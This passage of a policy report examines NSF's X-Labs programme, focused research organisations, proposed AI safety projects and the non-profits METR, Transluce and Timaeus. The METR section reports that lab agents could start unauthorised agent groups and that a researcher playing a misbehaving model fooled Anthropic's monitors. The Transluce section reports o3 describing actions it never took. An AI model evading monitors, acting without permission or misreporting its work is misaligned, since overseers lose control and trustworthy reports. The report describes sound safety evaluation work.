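MIT would therefore have to give up control over the observatory's inventions, budget and hiring, or let the team leave for a new organisation. NSF can transfer the contract without holding another competition.

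Lab leaders must also work full-time for the lab from Phase 1, unless NSF makes an exception. But NSF staff said in December 2025 that a lab could meet this rule by reimbursing a researcher's employer for salary and benefits. A professor might then keep a university post while working for an X-Lab. This should help with recruitment, since few tenured scientists want to resign for a two-year contract, but it leaves professors under the same pressure to publish as before.

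Universities could also benefit by giving their researchers a place to work in goal-directed teams with less internal administration, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026). Some universities are interested. For example, Stony Brook University's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* advertised the instruments competition, listing the funding amounts and deadlines.

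The test could be just as awkward for Convergent, because it has seats on its FROs' boards and reports some of their executives as its own employees. If NSF treats Convergent as Theia's parent institution, Theia will need a separate board and full control of its staff and inventions before Phase 1. Convergent could still provide accounting, legal advice and coaching, but it would lose much of its "mission control" role.

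NSF has one clear advantage over Convergent in judging Theia, because Convergent has a reason to keep its own projects alive, while NSF will compare Theia with six competitors before deciding whether it continues. But Convergent knows its teams much better than a federal official who sees a quarterly report. NSF could get some of that knowledge by asking Convergent for a written assessment, while leaving the decision to people who did not help start Theia.

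### Public tools or commercial platforms

NSF says it aims to turn early ideas and prototypes into "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". An FRO may also end as a company, but Convergent chooses projects partly because the market will not pay for them. The table compares X-Labs and FROs with Watney's original plan.

| | Watney's X-Labs | NSF's X-Labs | Usual FRO |
|---|---|---|---|
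| Funding | $10–50 million a year | Up to $50 million a year in Phase 1 | $20–50 million in total |
| Form of payment | Block grant | Mostly after each milestone | As much as possible secured before launch |
| Length | Seven years, with limited renewal | About three to four years to the end of Phase 1, then renewal | Three to seven years |
| Intended result | Depends on the award | A platform that investors will take further | A tool, dataset or method for a field |

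Public money can make sense even where a profit is likely in the end. A new kind of microscope may take five years to build and another ten to find its main market, which is too long for a typical venture capital fund. The public might also gain much more from the microscope than its makers could charge for it. But these are reasons to share early risks with industry, and they do not depend on the microscope being a public good.

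The difference would affect who can use a lab's technology. NSF requires a plan to make the technology "widely accessible" but also encourages companies to commercialise it. Those aims conflict if an investor wants exclusive rights, as the case of Forest Neurotech and Merge Labs suggests. Since each lab will own its inventions, NSF should settle during Phase 0 what academic researchers will be able to use and at what price. A lab will be much less willing to discuss those terms once a company has offered $200 million for exclusive rights.

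Several existing FROs would struggle to qualify. The instruments topic excludes software that is not part of an instrument, which would rule out the Lean FRO. NSF also expects results beyond papers and datasets, which would count against EvE Bio if it offered only its data on drugs. E11 Bio and PTI fit much better, because NSF's examples for the topic include sensors that record activity across a whole brain and microscopes that examine biological molecules without destroying them.

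Forest's scanner might have qualified in 2023. Now that investors have backed Merge, it could be excluded under a rule against technologies that already attract substantial venture capital. The rule is reasonable, but it requires NSF to find technologies that investors don't yet want but will in five years, and nobody, including investors, has a good record of doing that.

### Where the money comes from

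In June 2026 Mervis reported in *Science* that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic research programmes by 20% to 30% or more, although its total budget had fallen by only 3%. On 18 June, with little more than three months left in the financial year, one unit in the mathematics and physical sciences directorate learned that it would get 30% less than the previous year's budget of about $260 million, a loss of about $78 million. Van Deelen (2026) adds that the biology directorate lost $200 million.

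Anonymous sources inside and outside NSF told Mervis they suspected the money was going to X-Labs. The 2026 budget had contained no funding for the scheme. Rumours had also circulated for months that NSF was holding back $1 billion or more of the $8.1 billion Congress had approved for its eight research directorates. NSF declined to comment.

The cuts do not seem to have come from Congress. According to Zhang's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump’s proposed cuts*, Congress kept NSF's research account level and cut its education programmes by 20%, to $938 million. That cut of about $235 million could account for the whole $220 million fall that Mervis gives for the directorates. Congress also barred NSF from cutting any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level.

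A 30% cut to one unit does not necessarily break that rule, because other units in the same directorate might have received more. But the $200 million cut to biology did break it, unless that directorate's budget had grown enormously since 2024. For $200 million to be 5% of its budget, it would need $4 billion, about half of the money for all eight directorates.

The Federation of American Scientists says X-Labs is funded from the budget of the NSF directorate that runs it, the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP). Citing a *Nature* report, it calls the claim that money was diverted to X-Labs inaccurate. But in August, Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026) reported that NSF was withholding $1 billion for a special White House project. If that project is not X-Labs, both reports could be right, and university researchers have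 lost the money to something else.

X-Labs has needed little money so far. Phase 0 for the instruments topic costs at most $10.5 million, and no Phase 1 lab is due to start before August 2027. The program's $1.5 billion, spread evenly over ten years, is $150 million a year, or just under 2% of what Congress gave the directorates in 2026. X-Labs could account for a $1 billion gap in a single year only if NSF were setting aside two-thirds of the ten-year total at once.

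That is possible even if TIP is paying for X-Labs, since NSF could first have moved money into TIP from other directorates. NSF could settle this by publishing what Congress approved for each directorate in 2026, what each actually spent, and how much NSF has reserved for X-Labs. Until it does, there is strong evidence that basic research lost money but fairly weak evidence that X-Labs was the main reason.

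The timing would be bad even if the federation is right. By mid-June NSF had made an eighth as many new grants as a year earlier. *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the administration had also asked Congress to cut NSF's funding by 54% in 2027. Neal Lane, a former director of NSF, told *Physics World* that X-Labs was a "terrible idea" because the administration was trying to cut as much basic research as possible and put the money into an experimental programme, though *Physics World* found that critics did not object to the concept itself.

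Lane's worry applies to X-Labs too. Like FROs, they depend on universities for trained staff and early discoveries, and if university research shrinks by half, there will be fewer of both within a few years. The X-Labs' $1.5 billion, ten-year plan is also much less secure than a $30 million gift already in the bank, because NSF makes each phase subject to the availability of funds and Congress votes on NSF's budget every year.

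Oversight is another concern because the administration removed NSF's entire governing board in April 2026, and the agency has had no permanent director since April 2025. No university can overrule an X-Lab, but the lab still depends on NSF officials to accept its milestones and renew its contract. If those officials come under political pressure, a lab with a single government customer may be less independent than a professor with tenure. Publishing the milestones and the reasons for each go/no-go decision would make such pressure easier to detect.

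### Azoulay's objection and the evidence on long-term funding

Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, argued in *Science* in 2026 that people should be sceptical of government funding as the way to expand independent labs. The federation calls his case careful, but replies that philanthropy cannot pay for all the good projects and that X-Labs would take only about 2% of NSF's research budget. It adds that universities need to experiment anyway, because they have long covered part of the cost of research with other income, which is now under pressure.

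The small share of the budget is a good reason to allow an experiment, but it doesn't show that the experiment will work. The federation's evidence of success is weaker. It credits FROs with a 27-fold reduction in the cost of proteomics, but 27 is the number of samples PTI can put in one run. It also cites another TIP programme, in which $135 million of public money attracted more than $2 billion in matching commitments for nine regional hubs. Those commitments are promises of money, and they don't show whether the hubs produced better technology or whether the partners would have spent some of the money anyway.

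Some critics of new institutions would rather reform old ones. Jordi Cabana defends the Department of Energy's national laboratories, while Dan Recht and Ben Reinhardt doubt that such large institutions will change much (Recht, Reinhardt and Cabana 2026, *Debate*). The national laboratories already employ full-time scientists and engineers, so they are a fairer comparison for an X-Lab than a professor with four students. If a national laboratory could free 30 people from other duties for five years, it might build the same instrument as an X-Lab without a new organisation. NSF could test this by funding one to try.

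Azoulay has also produced some of the best evidence in favour of patient funding. Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied mainly on NIH grants. The institute appointed people for five years, let them change direction and tolerated early failure, while NIH grants were shorter and tied to a specified project. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that the institute's funding increased the number of papers scientists published by 39% and the number that ranked in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The institute's scientists also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

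The result supports long funding terms and freedom to change plans, but it applies only partly to FROs. The institute did not assign its money at random, so some of the difference may come from its skill at picking people who were about to do well. It also funded individual professors in their existing universities, which is closer to Watney's X01 than to funding a new organisation. Citations are also a poor measure of a tool's usefulness, because thousands of people may use it without ever citing it.

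It also raises a problem for NSF's design. The Howard Hughes scientists could fail early without losing their funding, while an X-Lab that misses its first milestones soon runs out of money. NSF has copied the large budgets of long-term institutional funding but not its tolerance for early failure, which may have mattered more.

Faherty (2026) concludes in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that nobody can properly judge most proposals for reforming the agency, because funders have run so few experiments and have no accepted way to measure the quality of research. X-Labs could help provide that evidence. If NSF funds seven Phase 0 teams in each of five topics and keeps one or two per topic, it will have 5 to 10 full labs and 25 to 30 teams that narrowly missed out. NSF could follow both groups for ten years and compare the labs with the highest-ranked teams that missed out, many of which will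 presumably continue in universities or companies.

The winners are likely to do better simply because NSF picked them and gave them far more money. The comparison should therefore use the cost of each working instrument and the number of outside labs that have adopted it, and should include instruments that losing teams built with other funding. NSF would have to choose these measures before Phase 1 and pay someone outside TIP to collect them. Watney told Zhang that X-Labs would not be a true experiment "unless there's some way for the thing to fail", and NSF has not yet said what would count as failure for the scheme as a whole.

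## Proposed FROs for AI safety and security

None of NSF's five X-Labs topics covers AI safety or software security, so people who want an FRO in either field have looked to think tanks, philanthropists and Britain's ARIA. Three of their ideas are specific enough to examine: building hardware to prove how companies use AI chips, rewriting large amounts of open-source software in a safer language, and making tools for stating exactly what a program should do. None appears to have become an FRO yet.

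### Hardware for trustworthy AI

When an AI company says its model passed a safety test, outsiders have to take its word or persuade it to give the model to an auditor. Few companies want to hand over their most valuable property. "Hardware for trustworthy AI" was one of the five concepts in the 2025 British founder residency. The team's plan is not public, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes a similar project.

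IFP would add a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. Both would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure, and the processor would monitor the data going in and out. If a developer's model passes a safety test, for example, the processor calculates a short digital fingerprint of the model and signs a statement that the model with this fingerprint passed. The secret key used to sign it never leaves the device. Anyone can check the signature without learning anything else about the model. If the developer later alters the model, its fingerprint changes and the old statement no longer applies. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and disables the chip.

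The same hardware could report where a chip is or how much computing a company used to train a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report that ARIA commissioned, says the hardware's most distinctive advantages are in international governance. For example, two governments that signed a treaty limiting AI training could check each other's data centres without seeing each other's models.

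Such reports cover only the chips that have the hardware. If a company trained a model on 10,000 new chips and 10,000 old ones, outsiders would see only half the computing. IFP therefore wants the technology ready for the data centres companies will build over the next few years, which it expects to hold most of the world's future AI hardware.

The processor could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the training of a very large model without a licence. Enforcement makes the processor more useful to governments but less attractive to chip buyers. davidad, a researcher who helped define the idea, lists being trustworthy to the owner among its requirements. An FRO could avoid some of this conflict by building a device that only reports, and leaving enforcement for later.

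IFP argues that no chipmaker, AI developer or data-centre company has the necessary mix of skills, resources and incentives, and that separate academic grants would produce slow and scattered work. Purely mathematical methods of proving how a model ran still need far too much computation. But some companies already sell part of the solution. MATS's *Lucid Computing* describes a business whose computing clusters produce cryptographic evidence of how and where an AI system ran. The enclosure in IFP's plan is meant to solve the harder problem of an owner who is willing to take the machine apart.

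IFP suggests $30 million over three years, for either an FRO or a DARPA-style programme. At $300,000 to $600,000 per person-year, that would pay for 17 to 33 people. They would build a prototype and show it working in realistic conditions, and industry would then develop the final product. IFP sets no earlier milestone. A sensible one would be to give outside specialists the device for three months and pay them if they could make it sign a false statement. If they succeeded on a small budget and the team did not know how to prevent it, the project should end.

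Experts disagree somewhat about how much science is missing. davidad divides the question of feasibility into six problems and says that not all of them are completely solved. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more optimistic and concludes that outsiders could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme it describes would install separate verification hardware in data centres, which might be easier to introduce than a new AI chip because the chipmaker would not have to redesign its product.

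There is no public record of who led the British team. The programme for Convergent Research's pitch day in December 2025 lists the topic without any names. ARIA gave no reason for passing the team over, and there is no public sign that the team found money elsewhere. ARIA may have felt that it was already covering the subject, since its Scaling Trust programme includes secure hardware among its basic technologies. It planned to launch that programme in February 2026, the month it announced that it had chosen two teams. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* also offers grants for technical research on the same idea.

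### The Great Refactor

Much of the world's basic software is in C, an old programming language that lets programs read and change memory with few checks. This C function sends a message back to whoever sent it:

```c
void send_back(char *message, int length) {
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
        putchar(message[i]);
}
```

If the message is `hello` and the length is 5, the function sends back five letters. But C doesn't check that the length is right. Someone who sends `hello` and claims it has 5,000 letters may get back the word and whatever is in the next 4,995 bytes of memory, which could include another user's password.

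Heartbleed, disclosed in 2014, was a mistake of this kind in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections. It affected at least half a million servers and cost an estimated $500 million or more to clean up. OpenSSL had five core developers at the time.

Rust, a newer language, prevents most such errors. A message in ordinary Rust code carries its own length, and the program stops if it tries to read past the end. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, also rejects many memory mistakes before the program runs. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, proposes an FRO that would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust before 2030. The essay cites an estimate that memory errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in code in C and the related language C++.

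Companies have much less reason to pay for repairs to a shared library than to protect their own code. Dnsmasq, which helps devices find one another on a network, is in most versions of Linux and in many home routers. It had one main maintainer in 2017, when researchers found several memory errors that let attackers run their own programs on some devices that used it. Academics also have little to gain from the work, because a faithful copy of an old library is hard to publish as a discovery. Bradley and Sastry considered a DARPA project and a new government team, but chose an FRO because it could recruit more easily, take private money and change its methods as AI improved.

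### What a dollar a line would buy

Bradley and Sastry's budget is $98.15 million over five years for 43 staff. They want the US government to provide $50–75 million and industry to pay 30–40% of the total. The budget works out to just under a dollar per line for 100 million lines of code.

| Item | Five-year cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, including benefits and taxes | $69.9 million | 70 cents |
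| Grants to the maintainers of open-source projects | $10 million | 10 cents |
| Rent, insurance, legal work, travel and other overheads | $8.25 million | 8 cents |
| AI services | $5 million | 5 cents |
| Outside security tests and rewards for finding bugs | $5 million | 5 cents |

The staff would include 15 Rust engineers to check the translations. Over five years, each would have to check 6.7 million lines, or about 6,000 every working day. Nobody can review code carefully at that speed, so software would have to do nearly all the checking, and people would look only at the parts it flagged. Bradley and Sastry plan an automatic checking system, but they also describe human review as the main bottleneck, and 15 reviewers would not be enough to remove it.

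Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. They assume that each memory error costs $3,000 to fix and has a 0.5% chance of leading to a $4.8 million incident, so removing one saves $27,000 on average. To save $2 billion, the FRO would have to remove about 74,000 memory errors. If these are 70% of all vulnerabilities, the original code must contain about one vulnerability per 950 lines. They don't give evidence for that rate. But even if it were ten times too high, the project would save twice what it cost, provided that people switched to the new libraries.

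That condition may be hard to meet. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that important systems often run outdated software. A new version of Dnsmasq, for example, would not protect a router whose owner never updates it. They also acknowledge that maintainers who don't know Rust may be reluctant to adopt it.

### What AI has done to the price

In 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's model Fable to rewrite Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in Rust. Bun's 535,496 lines were in Zig, which does not guarantee memory safety. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files. Sumner then set 64 AI agents to work in parallel, with two AI reviews of each change. The agents finished a first version in about two days, then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors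 and get the code to pass Bun's tests. The rewrite took 11 days and cost $165,000 in AI usage at list prices, or 31 cents a line.

Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand. At $300,000 per person-year, that would have cost $900,000, or $1.68 a line. AI therefore cut the cost by about four-fifths and the time by much more.

At Bun's rate, the AI for the Great Refactor would cost $31 million, six times what Bradley and Sastry budgeted for it. But the rewriting would need far fewer people. A hundred million lines is 187 times the size of Bun, and 15 engineers who each rewrote a Bun-sized project every 11 days would finish in less than five months. Including their pay, the rewriting would cost about $33 million, a third of the original budget.

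Few old libraries would be as easy to translate as Bun. Gergely points out that the method needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely thorough set of tests. Bradley and Sastry want to start with libraries that have few maintainers but enough tests to check a translation. However, a project that lacks maintainers will often lack tests too.

Tests also have to distinguish old mistakes from new ones. A good Rust version of `send_back` should behave differently from the original when somebody claims that `hello` has 5,000 letters. A checker that required identical behaviour would reject this repair, while one that allowed too many differences could miss a new bug. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026) announces a three-year doctoral project on problems like this at the University of Bristol. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, and the British government's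 research funder are paying for it. The project will test its methods on two of Ubuntu's security programs and treat AI-generated code as untrusted until there is evidence that it does what the original did.

Persuading people to use the new code could take longer than writing it. If the average library has 50,000 lines, the FRO would have to work with 2,000 libraries. The five staff assigned to outside developers would have less than three working days for each library, and the $10 million for maintainers would come to $5,000 per library. That might be enough for a conversation and some documentation, but not for years of repairs. The FRO would do better to rewrite a tenth as much code and spend ten times as much per library on adoption.

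### Does the Great Refactor still need an FRO?

Several organisations are already developing translation tools. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) reports that DARPA gave researchers at four universities $5 million to combine AI with formal methods, as part of a larger programme to translate C into Rust. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes an open-source tool from the same programme. At Microsoft, Galen Hunt wants to remove all C and C++ from the company's code by 2030. A job advert reproduced in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* sets a target of a million lines per engineer per month, nine times the rate that Bradley and Sastry's budget implies.

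ISRG, a long-running non-profit, is also getting safer software into use. Its *Four Years of Momentum* (2026) reports that ISRG's memory-safe version of sudo, the command that gives a user an administrator's powers, became the default in Ubuntu in late 2025. Canonical, which develops Ubuntu, chose it partly because it had good tests and committed maintainers. If an FRO translated a library and then left it behind, the library would soon lose both advantages.

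AI has therefore weakened the case for a large organisation whose main job is translation, and strengthened the case for paying people to write tests, check results and look after the new code. Much of that work never ends, so it suits ISRG better than an FRO. The checking system still looks right for an FRO. A team of 20 could build an open tool that compares old and new versions of a library, shows every difference and helps an engineer decide which ones matter. The team's first milestone could be to replace one important library in a major version of Linux within a year, with the agreement of the original maintainers.

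Bradley and Sastry suggest tying government money to milestones such as securing code that government software depends on, but they give no dates. In January 2026, IFP reported that it and other donors had given Bradley grants to explore founding a non-profit for this purpose. No such non-profit appears to have launched yet.

### Tools for saying what software should do

Rust prevents memory errors, but a program without them can still do the wrong thing. Formal verification can rule out many other mistakes, but only those that the specification covers. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

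Evan Miyazono founded the non-profit Atlas Computing partly to help people find omissions like this. It proposed AI tools that would draft a formal specification from old code or a description in ordinary language, then generate a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A person would still review the specification, which is usually shorter than the program. These tools could matter a great deal for AI safety because AI now writes more code than people can read.

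*Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2025) announced a grant to build prototypes, starting with descriptions of cryptography. Schmidt Sciences lists the work under a programme on trustworthy AI (*Evan Miyazono*). Miyazono became a research fellow at Convergent that summer and told Atlas Computing's supporters that the efforts on formal verification and hardware governance "both make more sense at the scale" of an FRO. No public source links Miyazono to the British hardware team.

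The verification FRO still has no public plan, so its budget, length and staffing are unknown. By February 2026 Atlas had broadened its aims and was raising money to start organisations for many kinds of AI risk, with a list of about 20 challenges in cybersecurity alone, according to *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2026). One of its researchers was also leading CSLib, the Lean library for computer science, and had begun to formalise Amazon's software for the large-number arithmetic that cryptography depends on. These projects are useful but do not work towards a single stated product.

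As an early milestone, an FRO could remove one requirement from each of 100 published specifications and measure how often reviewers notice the omission with and without the tool. This would test the part of verification that a proof assistant cannot do, which is checking that the specification itself is complete.

Companies can already attempt smaller jobs under contract. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an AI-assisted attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the code that Linux users run for WireGuard, a program for private internet connections. If the attempt fails, Galois will document where the tools or the AI fell short. Donors should probably wait for results from several such attempts before paying for an FRO, because the failures would show which tool is missing.

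Atlas also wrote an FRO proposal for Convergent on using AI to predict whether chemicals are toxic. Its announcement had suggested a forecasting contest modelled on CASP, the long-running competition to predict the shapes of proteins. The project was meant to show that AI could offer measurable safety guarantees in one limited field, as engineers do for bridges. Of Atlas's ideas, this one has the clearest product, a shared dataset and benchmark, but the least direct connection to the risks of advanced AI. Convergent has not announced an FRO based on it.

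### How the proposals meet the tests

The table applies the usual tests for an FRO-shaped problem to the three main proposals.

| Test | Trustworthy hardware | The Great Refactor | Specification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a definable product? | Yes, a prototype that outsiders can attack | Yes, though nobody has published a list of libraries | Not yet; the aims are still broad |
| Could 20–30 people build it in about five years without a scientific breakthrough? | Probably, if they can make the enclosure secure | Yes for translation, but reliable checking is harder | Unclear until more prototypes exist |
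| Would companies and universities leave it undone? | Mostly, though companies sell simpler versions | Less clearly than in 2025 | Partly; companies already verify small, important programs |
| Do people outside the team want it? | Governments may, but the plan needs chipmakers or data centres to agree | Users would benefit, but maintainers have to accept a new language | Some cryptographers and software companies do |

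The hardware proposal fits the FRO model best, but its main weakness is adoption. Unlike a new laboratory method, which a biologist can start using without anyone's permission, verification hardware is of little use until large companies install it. They may not do so without a law, a treaty or a customer that requires it. A government could fix this by promising that, after a certain date, it will buy computing only from data centres with approved hardware. Without such a commitment, a $30 million project might produce an excellent prototype that nobody uses.

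### Convergent's interest in AI safety

Convergent Research's page *Evan Miyazono* describes Miyazono's job as finding and addressing bottlenecks in "AI systemic security". Convergent has also stated an interest in AI control, cybersecurity and biosecurity, but it has not yet set up an FRO mainly for any of them. The Lean FRO and E11 Bio come closest, though the Lean FRO started with mathematics and E11 Bio with brain mapping.

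One reason may be that Convergent Research looks for an interested donor before it helps a team develop a full proposal. It asks for at least $10 million from a donor who wants to anchor a new FRO. For $1 million or more, a donor can pay founders to work full-time on the main risks while they write their plan. About $60,000 covers a workshop and a white paper. The $60,000 option would suit specification tools, which still need a clear target, while the hardware idea is ready for the $1 million option.

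Convergent has also ruled out three or four possible FROs, which it does not name, because they might do too much harm. In security, a tool that finds weaknesses in software or compares dangerous viruses could help attackers as well as defenders. The three proposals here carry less of this risk, since a Rust library or a better specification offers little to an attacker.

Funding for this kind of work is increasing. IFP reported in January that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases. The foundation already supports Convergent, and that support would be awkward for a hardware FRO whose device is meant to check claims by companies such as OpenAI. Such an FRO should have other large donors and publish its designs, so that people don't have to trust its funders.

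Good plans are scarce. When IFP asked for more proposals in January, its list of wanted projects included AI agents that monitor other AI systems, standard tests that developers cannot easily game, and a clearing house for early signs of biological attacks. Most had only a sentence or two of description and no team or budget. The British residency will return in 2027, according to ARIA's *Activation Partners*, and could turn one or two of these ideas into full proposals. A hardware team would have a stronger case this time if it had a data-centre operator willing to install its prototype.

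## METR, Transluce and Timaeus: AI safety non-profits compared with the FRO model

AI safety already has independent non-profits with full-time researchers, and some of them build things that everyone else can use. A donor with $30 million has to ask what a new FRO would do that a large grant to one of these groups would not. METR, Transluce and Timaeus do very different kinds of work, so comparing them gives a good idea of where an FRO would help.

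### METR: measurements and company reviews

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Its website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, as well as leaders and policy specialists. It received $13.6 million in 2024, nearly all in donations, and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute.

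METR's best-known output is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent has an even chance of completing. The length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which number over a hundred and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form, where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks:

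*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When a task's length *t* equals the time horizon *h*, the chance of success *p* is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If *b* were 1, GPT-5 would have an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 34 minutes. The time horizon doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

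The best agents' time horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). But METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Since May 2026 it has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

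METR also reviews what companies do with their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the review found that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small group of agents running without permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's planning notes. Anthropic can act on this finding, which an outsider probably could not have made.

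### Transluce: tools for inspecting AI systems

Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024. Its main tool, Docent, uses AI to search records of what AI agents did during a test, helping people find behaviour such as cheating. An agent can leave thousands of lines of records from one task, and a test may include hundreds of runs, so nobody can read them all.

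Transluce said in a donor appeal from about the end of 2025 that more than 25 organisations had used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and government evaluators. That is better evidence of outside use than E11 Bio or PTI has, though the count is self-reported and Transluce did not say how often each organisation used the tool. Transluce also tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release and found that it persistently produced reports of actions it had not taken.

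Transluce's appeal sought $11 million for the year, including $2 million through Manifund, a website for funding such projects. Sixty per cent would go on expanding research, including a tenfold increase in computing. At $300,000 per person-year, $11 million would pay for about 37 people, so the team is presumably smaller. About a fifth of Transluce's funding was earned revenue. It hopes to build this revenue into a sustainable business, with donations subsidising work in the public interest.

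### Timaeus: a theory of how models learn

Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and others founded Timaeus in 2023 to apply singular learning theory to AI safety. Some of its first money came through Manifund. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory to address a problem in measuring a model's complexity. Statisticians often measure complexity by counting a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That count is misleading for neural networks, because many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour.

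Watanabe's theory instead measures a solution's complexity by how much the model's parameters can vary with little increase in error. If a model has a single parameter, *w*, and its error is *w*², the settings with an error below 0.0001 run from −0.01 to 0.01. If its error is *w*⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide. In general, the volume of settings with an error below ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, and a lower λ means a simpler solution.

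With *n* training examples and an average error of *L*, the theory predicts that learning will favour the solution with the lowest value of *nL* + λ log *n*. Suppose a crude solution has *L* = 0.02 and λ = 10, while a more accurate one has *L* = 0.01 and λ = 50. Learning should favour the crude solution up to about 43,000 examples and the accurate one after that. A model might therefore change how it solves a problem quite suddenly during training. Researchers who could detect the change might catch a dangerous ability or aim as it formed.

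The formula describes an idealised learner, not the step-by-step method developers use to train real models, so researchers have to check whether it applies to those models. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked an estimate of λ while training a language model with about three million parameters, and used it to divide the training into five stages. The model first learned common pairs of words, then longer phrases, and later how to continue patterns from earlier in a text. This is encouraging, but the leading models are many thousands of times larger, and it is much easier to recognise that a model has learned to copy a pattern than that it has acquired a bad goal.

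### What the FRO form would add

| FRO feature | METR | Transluce | Timaeus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One main product | No; measurements, company reviews and research | Partly; Docent is one of several tools | No; a theory and ways of testing it |
| Budget fixed for the whole project | No; it keeps raising money | No; an annual target plus earned revenue | No; it depends on successive grants |
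| Limited life | No end announced | No end announced | No end announced |
| Output for the whole field | Partly; it publishes results and some software but keeps many test tasks private | Yes, mostly open-source tools | Yes, papers and software |

All three already employ teams of people to work together, which university labs usually don't. The FRO model would add funding for several years, a single product and an end date. The funding could help most, since METR's net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered only about eight months of spending at that year's rate, and it had to keep raising money while it worked. Having a single product and an end date would hinder METR. It could not have spent weeks testing Anthropic's monitors if it built only its task suite, and it would have less influence on companies now if it planned to close in 2028.

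### Who pays for independent safety research

The largest donor in the field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical commentary, says Coefficient Giving directs roughly a third of AI safety funding. This can only be a rough estimate because donors and companies report their spending differently.

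*A Call for AI Safety Research* announced that Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas over five months in 2025. Open Philanthropy would consider funding both new and existing organisations, including FROs, but set a higher bar for new ones. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million. A $5 million grant would cover a quarter of the smallest budget that Convergent considers usual for an FRO.

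Coefficient Giving gives larger grants to groups it knows. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from it in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The second grant is as large as one for an FRO, although Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is not an FRO. New organisations usually get less. Two former Google researchers recently started Sampura Research, which is building a combined human and AI system for judging whether AI behaves safely. It started with $6.5 million and another $4.2 million pledged, and Coefficient Giving funded the first 18 months. One of the founders had asked for a small grant to cover research expenses, and Coefficient Giving encouraged him to propose something more ambitious.

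One dominant donor can get a new group started quickly, but its preferences then shape the field. The donor's links to AI companies also matter to groups that judge those companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president and joined Anthropic in January 2025. METR does not list Coefficient Giving among its named donors. More money may come from elsewhere. EA Funds has launched a fund for transformative AI and argues that donors should spend more now, before an expected wave of new philanthropy.

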